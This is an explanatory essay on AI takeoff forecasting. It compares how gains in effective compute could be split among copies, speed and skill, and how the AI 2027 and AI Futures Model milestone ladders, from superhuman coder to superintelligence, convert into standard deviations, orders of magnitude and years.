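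### Greenblatt's six-OOM example

Greenblatt converts each OOM of effective compute into 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and the 1.2 SDs of skill (or 20-fold improvement in rank) already described. He speculates that a company could achieve all three at once, though some other mix might be more useful.

His example starts when AI research is fully automated, with 20,000 copies each working at 50 times human speed. Multiplying the two gives the labour of a million researchers. Six OOMs then have this effect:

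| | Start | Growth per OOM | After six OOMs | Greenblatt's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3x | 14.6 million | 20 million |
| Speed | 50x | 1.25x | 191x | 200x |
| Copies × speed | 1 million | 3.75x | 2.8 billion | 4 billion |

The exact multipliers are 3⁶ = 729 for copies and 1.25⁶ ≈ 3.8 for speed, which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000 and 4. (If "3x" is short for the square root of ten, about 3.16, then 1,000 is exact.) The rounding adds over 40% to the total labour, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the estimate.

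Greenblatt gets the starting speed of 50x by multiplying four advantages: 3x from working at all hours without getting tired, 5x from thinking faster, 2x from better coordination, and 2x from varying the amount of compute or handing easier work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60x, which he rounds down partly because he worries that it is too high.

An AI that already works around the clock can't gain more hours, so the fourfold increase has to come from the other three advantages. If it all came from direct speed, the AI would go from 5 to 20 times human speed in any given hour. That is very fast, but someone who reads "200x" might imagine a speed ten times higher.

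A company may have reason to run more copies of its AI as well as make it smarter. Greenblatt expects that some work will benefit more from extra workers than from extra intelligence, and that companies will use weaker, cheaper models for it. A company trying to fit several generations of AI into one year would also have to shorten its training runs, which favours smaller and faster models.

Shorter training runs are a fourth use of the gain. Forethought models this in a variant of its simulation where training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating run, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software, and the variant adds a sixth doubling to allow for the faster training. This hardly changes the results. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it.

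### The same multipliers from a different start

Forethought's paper describes a similar outcome, in which 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, become 30 million at 120 times human speed. Total labour grows from 900,000 researcher-equivalents to 3.6 billion, close to Greenblatt's figures.

The agreement isn't independent evidence, because Forethought takes its multipliers of 1,000 and 4 from Greenblatt. Forethought supplies only the starting point, an imagined company that replaces each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 AIs. Those AIs would match the company's average researcher, so calling them top experts slightly overstates the starting point, as Forethought acknowledges.

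For skill, Forethought uses Greenblatt's rank model. It assumes that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the distance from median to best is three OOMs of rank. Greenblatt's eight OOMs of rank are then 2.7 times that distance, which Forethought rounds to 3.

### From cheaper training to cheaper running

Effective compute measures the efficiency of training, but the number of copies depends on how much compute each copy takes to run. Forethought estimates that a 4-fold gain in training efficiency makes running a model of the same ability 2 to 4 times as efficient.

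The lower figure applies when better software achieves the same ability with a smaller model. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model half the size also needs half as much training text. Training compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so it falls to a quarter, while the compute needed to run the model only halves. The higher figure applies when software makes the computation itself more efficient, for example by doing the same arithmetic with fewer operations. Training and running the model then both take a quarter as much compute.

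The same reasoning applies if a company keeps its training budget the same and uses the gain to make a smarter model. In the first case, the new model is the same size as the old one and costs the same to run, so the company gets more skill but no more copies. In the second case, each operation costs a quarter as much, so the company can afford to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. This model costs half as much to run as the old one.

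For six OOMs, the possibilities are:

| How the software saves compute | Copies if skill stays the same | Copies if the whole gain goes into skill |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models trained on less text | 1,000x | 1x |
| Cheaper computation | 1,000,000x | 1,000x |

Greenblatt's split, with six OOMs of skill and 1,000 times the copies, matches the bottom right of the table. It therefore assumes the more favourable kind of software progress, but it doesn't necessarily count the gain twice. If each kind contributed half of the six OOMs, the same gain in skill would leave only about 32 times as many copies.

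A copy that runs four times as fast normally uses four times the compute per hour, which would cut the number of copies from 1,000 times the original number to 250 times. Techniques that only reduce the compute needed to run models could offset this loss. Forethought lists several, including storing a model's numbers less precisely and reusing earlier calculations when an agent reads the same material again.

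We can't yet tell from data on running costs which kind of progress is more common. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses prices of openly available models to track the compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That compute fell about 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This rate is what we'd expect from smaller models if training efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, but it fits more efficient computation if training efficiency grows only threefold.

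### Counting skill as extra copies

A forecaster needs a common unit to compare different splits. Forethought uses the number of copies, and counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of that number.

At this rate, an OOM of effective compute is worth 100 times as many copies, and six OOMs are worth a trillion times as many. For six OOMs, the estimate of 1.7 from machine-learning experiments would give 16 billion times as many, and the estimate of 2.5 from productivity studies would give a thousand trillion. The estimates differ modestly for one doubling, but the difference grows to almost five OOMs over six OOMs of effective compute.

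In Forethought's simulation, extra copies speed up research only modestly, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work and share the same compute for experiments. In the median case, multiplying the number of copies by n makes research n^0.3 times as fast, so doubling them makes it only 1.23 times as fast.

Speed is more valuable than extra copies, because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. In a rough calculation of the initial effect of automation, Forethought gives the number of researchers an exponent of 0.3 and their speed an exponent of 0.5. Running 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Making them all think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, so progress is about 15 times as fast overall.

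These exponents can be applied to Greenblatt's example:

- A thousandfold increase in copies makes research about 8 times as fast.
- A fourfold increase in speed makes it twice as fast, as much as a tenfold increase in copies would.
- The whole six OOMs, valued at a trillion copies, make it about 4,000 times as fast, so the extra skill has to supply the remaining factor of 250.

This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the 4,000 isn't a forecast. But it does show that most of the value in Forethought's unit comes from skill, the part with the weakest evidence. Nobody has tested the exchange rate over anything close to six orders of magnitude.

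Forethought also estimates r by counting only improvements in running costs, which gives skill no value. It gets a value between 1 and 2 and concludes that progress would still be fairly likely to speed up. But this estimate leaves out the reductions Forethought later made to its main estimate. Applying them would lower r to between 0.3 and 0.6, and progress would slow down. In this model, a company that used better software only to run more copies probably wouldn't get an explosion.

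### Whether enough copies can equal a better researcher

Tadepalli objects to the idea of a common unit. If copies and skill are interchangeable, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

This is a strong objection to using the exchange rate across large differences in ability. Two average researchers may well be worth one slightly better one, but a trillion copies of an AI might all miss the same idea that a system several SDs more able would have.

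Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Neither can replace the other, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks.

An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to be above 1. The model's central estimates, based on recent trends, are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli says this shouldn't be read as a probability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations, so the supply of AI labour is the likelier constraint, which counts against putting the whole gain into capability.

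But Tadepalli's "capability" differs from skill in Greenblatt's example. An AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, because the model treats one outstanding piece of work as equal to many adequate ones. The objection about Radford therefore still applies within each task, as Tadepalli admits. The model also never reaches full automation, so it describes the lead-up to Greenblatt's starting point better than what follows.

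### Different kinds of compute

Exchange rates also depend on where a company uses its compute. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, show scores on the mathematics competition AIME rising with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. This fits a later chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

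An OOM of reinforcement learning was therefore worth about half an OOM of longer thinking. The earlier experiment with the board game Hex suggests that an OOM of ordinary training compute is worth about 1.2 OOMs of thinking. If that also holds for language models, it would take about 2.4 OOMs of reinforcement learning to match one OOM of ordinary training. This estimate is very rough, but it is a good reason not to convert every kind of OOM at the same rate.

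These results also show how easily a forecast can count the same gain twice. With its extra reinforcement learning, o3 could match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. With the same chips, a company could either complete about three times as many tasks at o1's level or let o3 think for as long as o1 did and get better answers, but not both.

Greenblatt's rate of skill is partly based on these models, so some of that skill may depend on longer thinking. Using three times as many tokens per task would cancel the 3x increase in copies from one OOM.

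The charts cover only early reasoning models and one kind of mathematics problem. They also show only the effect of adding compute, whereas a software explosion would improve the methods too. Automated researchers might find a much more efficient form of reinforcement learning, which would change the exchange rates again.

### Organising millions of researchers

Even if a company could run 20 million copies, it might not have enough useful work for them to do at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most models of an explosion leave out this limit. In these models, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even with diminishing returns.

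Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Trammell calls tools for dividing and combining researchers' work "parallelization technology". Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AIs on one project, are an early example.

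AI research has two limits of this kind. Some steps in an experiment have to happen in order, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine them. This should be easier for AIs than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, but not an unlimited one.

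Suppose that in Greenblatt's example, the available tools allow only a million copies to be used well. Growth from 20,000 to 20 million copies would then count as a 50-fold increase instead of a thousandfold one. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, research would become about 3 times as fast instead of about 8 times.

The limit would rise as the tools improved, and Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

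Nobody knows which of these is most likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as improving the training of a small language model, and finding the point where extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, the number of copies is probably the least informative part of a forecast, because the chips may be able to run many more AIs than could contribute.

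### Using skill and speed instead of numbers

A company that can't use more copies can put its gain toward something else. Trammell accepts that AIs could also become more intelligent, and that developers could make copies think less alike. Today's copies share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

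Skill, in the form of research taste, also makes better use of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste with that of human experts and estimates that the value of taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the ECI. When the AI Futures Project's model uses this rate, taste alone makes progress speed up in 88% of simulations, compared with 51% before. That result depends on an assumption about the parts of taste that *TasteVal* didn't measure, but more copies might never improve the choice of experiments.

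Speed is a less complete substitute. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast can plan an experiment and interpret the results quickly, but it still has to wait while the experiment runs. If a training run takes a week and the thinking before and after it takes another week, even instant thinking would only double the pace. Smaller experiments or faster chips would then help more.

A company can also gain skill by running fewer copies and letting each think for longer. If it gave up the whole thousandfold increase in copies, it could use that compute for three OOMs more thinking. At the Hex rate, this would improve skill as much as about 2.5 OOMs of training, or 3 SDs at Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM. The company would have 20,000 copies that were about 10 SDs better than at the start, instead of 20 million that were 7 SDs better. But each copy would take about a thousand times as long to answer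 unless it could do much of that thinking in parallel, and the fourfold gain in speed would be far too small to make up for that.

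## Placing the result on a ladder of milestones

A forecaster who divides a gain among copies, speed and skill may get a result that few readers can picture, such as "7 SDs better than at the start". Some forecasters instead start by describing a series of future systems in comparison with people, and then estimate how hard it would be to get from each system to the next.

Kokotajlo and Lifland built such a ladder for AI 2027. They find mathematical models informative but are wary of relying on them to predict qualitative changes in performance, so they use capability levels alongside economic models fitted to past data. The method also lets forecasters ask questions that people at AI companies can answer. Few researchers have any intuition about what three orders of magnitude of effective compute would do, but as Lifland told AXRP, they have some about how much better their best colleague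 is than a typical one.

### The AI 2027 ladder

The ladder has four rungs:

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, on 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers |
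| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its median and best researchers, again with 30 times the speed and numbers |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the median and best professionals in the whole field |

"Thirty times as fast" means finishing a task in a thirtieth of the time, which isn't the same as thinking 30 times as fast. The coder and the researcher must also be broad enough to replace top people with different specialities.

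Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between researchers by the value of their labour, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work must be worth 16 times the best researcher's. They also assume the logarithm of this value follows a normal distribution within the company, so equal ratios correspond to equal numbers of SDs.

The top two milestones are therefore multiples of a gap in ability between people. For a SIAR, the gap is between the median and best researchers at one AI company. For ASI, it is between the median and best professionals in an entire field. The field's gap is usually wider because a leading company has already selected its staff. The factor of two is a convention, so reaching twice the gap rather than 1.8 times has no special significance.

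### How long people would need

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance between rungs by asking how long human researchers would take to cover it by improving software alone. In this thought experiment, the company has built one system but can't use it to help develop the next. Its staff and stock of chips don't grow, and it can't train a model with more compute than it used for the superhuman coder.

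| Step | Median human-only time | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 1.5 to 10 years, if it takes any time |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |

The step from SC to SAR might take no time, because coding could be the last skill that AI masters. Otherwise, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would take about two years if the company only has to build new training environments that need no more compute than the old ones. They guess about five years if the environments need much more compute, or if the company has to solve a scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

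The 19 years come from the guess behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of r, that total research effort grows from 10 to 15 years, or 1.5 times, while AI goes from the level of the company's median researcher to that of its best. A SIAR is two gaps further up, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

The calculation assumes that the same percentage increase in total effort always produces the same percentage increase in the value of the AI's labour. A fixed staff adds the same amount of effort every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, so the first gap takes 5 years, the second 7.5 and the third 11.25. Without diminishing returns, the second and third would take 10 years together instead of nearly 19.

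Returns could also diminish faster than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that each doubling of effort should produce less improvement as AI approaches the limits of software, but they leave this effect out because they expect it to matter little over short periods.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the 19-year figure comes from the guess that the first gap takes 5 years. If that gap took 10 years, the same formula would give 20 × 2² − 20, or 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the first gap is 1 to 25 years. Putting the ends of that range into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, almost exactly the published range.

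They estimate the distance from SIAR to ASI as a multiple of the distance from SAR to SIAR. Getting far enough above the best person in the whole field takes slightly less than one such distance, and extending the skill from AI research to every other cognitive task takes about half of one. They settle on a multiple of 1.5, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. The formula gives about 80 years with median inputs, and sampling the inputs from their full ranges gives the published median of 95 years.

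Kokotajlo and Lifland say the upper limit of a million years is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that progress would slow drastically before ASI if the company never got more compute. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a shorter and narrower estimate for SAR to SIAR of 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27.

These are not forecasts of calendar time, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect automated researchers to work so much faster than people that the 19 years shrink to about four months and the 95 years to about two months. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for ASI would be April 2028.

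Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. No company has ever kept the same staff and chips for two decades, so nobody has observed how much progress that would produce.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates coding and research taste separately. It also changed the ladder:

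| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all the company's human coders without slowing it down, compared with having those coders and no AI, on 5% of its compute |
| SAR | Match a research staff in which everyone has the best researcher's taste, on 1% of the company's compute, while also qualifying as an AC |
| SIAR | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best, within the same compute limits |
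| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the median professional and the best |

The newer definitions no longer require 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, so AC is easier to reach than the old superhuman coder. For the same reason, "SIAR" describes a more demanding system in a forecast from April 2025 than in one from December.

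TED-AI is a new rung for AI that matches experts outside AI research. To qualify, a system would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given three months and the resources of a large technology company. It would only need to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half the country's AI compute. ASI has to do the same range of jobs at its higher level. The AI Futures Project warns that its conversion from skill at AI research to these general abilities is very rough.

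The new definition of SIAR uses SDs explicitly. It measures them as Greenblatt does, by ranking the AI among researchers from many parallel Earths, so his exchange rates apply directly.

The "median professional" in the definition of ASI has also changed, and now means the median person if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. This keeps the ASI threshold from depending on how large or selective a profession is, but also raises it. If people who enter a profession are typically 1 SD better suited to it than the average SAT-taker, the gap between median and best grows by 1 SD, and the ASI threshold rises by 2 SDs relative to the best human.

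In the median simulation, the climb from coding automation to ASI is slower than AI 2027 predicted, mainly because research taste grows more slowly in the new model. Improvements in taste alone produce ever-faster doublings in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027's median case. The model happens to give the same 38% chance that the whole climb is as fast as AI 2027's median, but that figure also reflects growing compute and better coding. Growing compute makes very slow climbs less likely too, since a company whose software progress stalls can wait for more chips.

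Lifland told AXRP that his median is about 1.25 years from AC to TED-AI and two years from AC to ASI, but his 80th percentile for reaching ASI is around ten years. Subtracting his median date for AC from his median date for TED-AI would give about three years, more than twice his actual estimate. The difference between the medians of two skewed distributions generally isn't the median of the difference, so published median dates are an unreliable way to estimate the time between milestones.

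### Revisions in 2026

Most changes in early 2026 concerned the bottom of the ladder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model depends too heavily on time horizon. Changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

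*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly deals with this by giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that AC corresponds to 20x. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

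The same update made two opposing changes to the upper rungs. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before it can use a software improvement, which makes very fast climbs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves by about 10%, after seeing early results from a new test. The 38% figure is also out of date, since the *TasteVal* results described earlier imply a much higher one.

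The forecasters now assume for all the dates that development goes as fast as is technically possible. They admit that they hadn't been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming it while their published notes implied the opposite.

### Converting between rungs, SDs, OOMs and years

The rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM in Redwood Research's essay links the ladder to effective compute. In Greenblatt's example, a company's best few researchers are 3 SDs above its median researcher, which puts a SIAR 6 SDs above them. Closing that gap takes five OOMs, or a little over four years of recent progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

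The table extends this to the other steps, using Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that ASI is 1.5 times as far above a SIAR as a SIAR is above a SAR. It does not account for the differences in speed and numbers.

| Step | SDs | OOMs | Years at 15x a year | Years at 10x a year | Human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's median researcher to SAR | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| SAR to SIAR | 6 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 19 |
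| SIAR to ASI | 9 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 95 |

We can check the last step against Greenblatt's field of 2 million people. The best person in it is about 5 SDs above the median, and ASI has to be another 10 SDs up, at 15. The company's best researchers are at 4.5, so a SIAR is at 10.5 and needs 4.5 more SDs to reach ASI's level in AI research. This is three-quarters of the 6 SDs between SAR and SIAR, which fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's "a bit less" than one. Adding the half of that distance they allow for generality gives 7.5 SDs. The table has 9 because they rounded their multiple up from 1.25 to 1.5.

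The same step takes 4 normal years or 19 human-only years because chips and researchers increase in a normal year of recent progress but not in a human-only year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, five OOMs take five normal years. If software supplies half of normal progress, they take ten years of software progress at the usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first gap takes five human-only years, so two gaps at that pace would also take ten. The remaining 8.75 years come from diminishing returns, which a growing company normally offsets by hiring people and buying chips. The two ten-year figures agree partly by luck, since the five years are a guess.

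Both numbers are useful, but for different forecasts. Someone who expects "five years of recent progress" should compare that with the 4 to 5 years and conclude that a SAR would roughly reach the SIAR rung. Comparing it with the 19 human-only years would suggest that the SAR would cover only a quarter of the distance.

The result depends on the size of the company. If skill is normally distributed, the best person in 100 is about 2.3 SDs above the median, the best in 1,000 about 3.1 and the best in 10,000 about 3.7. A SIAR would have to be above the best person by twice that distance, which takes 3.9, 5.2 or 6.2 OOMs. A company could therefore make the same AI fall short of SIAR by hiring more people, which is an odd property for a measure of AI. The definition also doesn't specify who counts as one of "the company's researchers".

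*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also converts effective compute to ECI points, assuming that every OOM adds the same number of points and that the top score currently rises by 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, the step from SAR to SIAR takes about 64 points. That is about 2.7 times the 24-point difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Greenblatt assumes that the AI starts half an SD below the best AI researchers, so gaining 7.2 SDs from six OOMs would put it 6.7 SDs above them, slightly past the SIAR milestone. At 1 SD per OOM, it would finish 5.5 SDs above them, just short of SIAR. In the rank model, it would be only about 2.4 SDs above them, less than halfway to SIAR. Outside AI research, Greenblatt's main estimate puts the AI about 6 SDs above the best human, while ASI requires 10.

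Software improvements alone may not be enough to reach ASI. Forethought's simulation begins with AI that matches a company's average researcher and assumes that software can improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs, with every value in that range equally likely. If the average researcher is close to the median one, the table puts SIAR 7.5 OOMs above this starting point and ASI 15 above it. Software alone would then reach SIAR in 85% of cases and ASI in only 10%. This estimate is crude because it combines two sets of guesses, and growing compute would raise both percentages. But it gives a concrete reason why the human-only time to ASI has such a long upper tail.

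### Testing the threefold gap

Forethought suggests that six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, could turn AIs at the level of top experts into AIs whose lead over the top human expert is about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. These systems would seem to be well past SIAR, which requires a lead of only twice that gap.

The figure of three relies on Forethought's assumption that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. In Greenblatt's example, the median employee is much weaker, only 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field. That person would rank about 134,000th in a field of 2 million.

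The next table repeats the calculation under both assumptions and for the median of the whole field. It uses Greenblatt's eight OOMs of rank first, then his 7.2 SDs.

| Median expert | Gap to the top in OOMs of rank | AI's lead, in gaps | Gap to the top in SDs | AI's lead, in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee, 1,000th in the world | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Company employee, about 134,000th | 4.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
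| Median of a field of 2 million | 6.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

(The middle row measures to the company's best few researchers, at 4.5 SDs, and the other rows measure to the best person in the world.)

Forethought's "about three" is reasonable if "a median expert" means someone at a leading AI company. But a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a typical member of the profession, and then the lead is less than one and a half gaps, which is too small for ASI. The pace of progress matters less. If growth were 15-fold a year instead of tenfold, six years would be about seven OOMs, and the 2.4 in the middle row would rise to 2.8.

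The result also depends on where the AIs start. The AIs in Forethought's simulation begin about two OOMs of rank below the top experts in this claim, so six years of progress puts them six OOMs above the top expert instead of eight. That is exactly twice the three-OOM gap, so these AIs would only just reach SIAR.

Forethought uses this result to compare its forecast with AI 2027, whose median forecast goes from superhuman coder to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in eight months. If the superhuman coder is roughly Forethought's starting point, AI 2027 predicts six years of progress in those eight months. Forethought guesses that artificial superintelligence is another four years of progress away, which AI 2027 covers in another five months. Forethought's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of anything faster. Converting with standard deviations would make AI 2027 look more extreme,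 because that model puts SIAR 7.5 orders of magnitude above the average researcher, while Forethought's use of ranks puts it six above.

### Rungs that nobody has seen

One objection to the ladder is that nobody has observed anything above SAR. Forecasters can compare a median researcher with the best one because both exist. Doubling that distance and adding it to the top defines a higher level of research ability, but it doesn't show that a mind could reach it, or that the next SD would take as much effective compute as the last. METR's simpler model ends at the automation of AI research for a related reason. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't represent the feedback from superhuman taste that would take AI from SAR to ASI.

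Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the best researchers don't seem close to a limit. Research taste seems to have a long upper tail, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best person alive had exactly the highest possible level. They draw an analogy to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The best possible human might likewise be as far above today's best researchers as those researchers are above their more ordinary peers. A thousand or a million Earths might contain such a person, whom they loosely equate with a SIAR.

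Kokotajlo and Lifland add that possible humans are only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. AI developers can change a system's size, structure and way of learning much more freely than biology allows. They call all of this highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea until he can no longer stand and now wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

The reply makes a ceiling right at the top of the human range look unlikely, but the argument about humans doesn't extend to a SIAR. If one gap is the distance between the best researchers and their peers, the argument supports ability one gap above the best, while a SIAR needs two. Suppose each Earth has an AI company with 1,000 researchers. The best researcher at one company is about 3.1 SDs above the median, and the best across a million Earths is about 6 SDs above it, or roughly one gap higher. Finding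 a SIAR this way would take about 10^17 Earths. If human ability tops out 7 to 9 SDs above the median, as Greenblatt guesses, no number of Earths would be enough. At least half of the distance therefore depends on the claim about non-human minds, which is plausible but much harder to quantify.

Kokotajlo and Lifland defend using their judgement anyway. They argue that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively and that refusing to guess would leave no forecast at all. That seems fair, as long as readers treat the upper rungs as units of distance and not as systems whose behaviour anyone can describe.

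We may soon have some evidence about AI capability just above that of human experts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Claude Fable 5 still scored below human researchers in Anthropic's test with AI safety proposals, so the evidence is mixed on whether AI has reached expert level. If the first result holds up, the next few models' scores on the same tasks would show whether taste keeps improving at the same rate beyond expert level.

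## Judging what skill above the best humans is worth

A system can be far more skilled than any person without achieving much more. Even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. But in AI research, a slightly better choice of experiments might save a company months. A forecast of "6 SDs above the best human" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much extra skill improves results, which will differ from one kind of work to another.

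Nobody can observe this rate above the human range, so forecasters estimate how much more the best people achieve than ordinary ones and assume that the pattern continues. Nearly all their evidence is about AI research, and most of it is researchers' opinions of their colleagues.

### How much more the best researchers achieve

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people instead of its median. The median answer was 6.25x, higher than the 4x that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. Experiment selection alone (choosing experiments and interpreting their results) accounted for 3.25x. If the parts multiply, engineering accounts for the remaining 1.9x.

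Both companies in the question are imaginary. A real company already employs its best people alongside everyone else, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising the whole staff to the top level would give about half of the benefit on a log scale. They put the gain at 2.5x, the square root of 6.25, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 5.

Answers from eight friends of the forecasters are a weak basis for any number. Respondents may also have overrated some researchers' skill, because a researcher's reputation depends partly on luck and on having had a large share of the company's chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high pay of top researchers as further evidence. This helps a little, but companies also pay to keep people away from competitors or to hire someone who knows a competitor's methods.

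The value of skill above the best humans also depends on how a company uses its best people. The AI Futures Model averages the taste of all the researchers, counting someone at the 99.9th percentile as 3.7 times as good as the median. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, objects that the top 0.3% of researchers contribute more than this because they set directions for everyone else. If so, the company already gets much of the benefit of their taste, and filling it with copies of them would help less than the average suggests. But an AI only slightly better than them could improve the direction of the whole company.

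A later survey of twelve people is more useful for extrapolation, because it gives some idea of whether skill becomes less valuable near the top. The AI Futures Project used the answers to compare how much taste improves per SD from the 90th percentile to the best researcher with how much it improves per SD from the median to the best. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. A ratio of 1 means that each SD multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same amount from the median to the best.

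For example, suppose the best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 SDs above the median and has 3.7 times the median's taste. With a ratio of 1, each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. The researcher at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median's taste, and the best researcher has about 2.2 times that. The survey shows no sign of diminishing returns up to that point, though the model's developers advise taking it "with a huge grain of salt".

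### Extending the pattern above the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn these differences in skill into research speed-ups. Their "progress multiplier" is the number of weeks human researchers alone would need to match one week of software progress made with AI.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Increase from the previous milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | – | Guesses about the time that fast coding would save |
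| SAR | 25x | 5x | Surveys about speed, compute and skill |
| SIAR | 250x | 10x | Two gaps of 3.25x each |
| ASI | 2,000x | 8x | A further 18x, reduced for diminishing returns |

The 25x for a SAR, an AI that matches the best human researcher, includes the benefit of speed and numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland start by imagining that every researcher works 30 times as fast with the same chips. Each would have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work, and informal polls suggest that this would cut progress to about 22% of the full speedup, so the 30x becomes 7x. Having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the gain by another 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. AIs that are copies of each other would share the same blind spots, which might remove about half of the gain and leave 26x.

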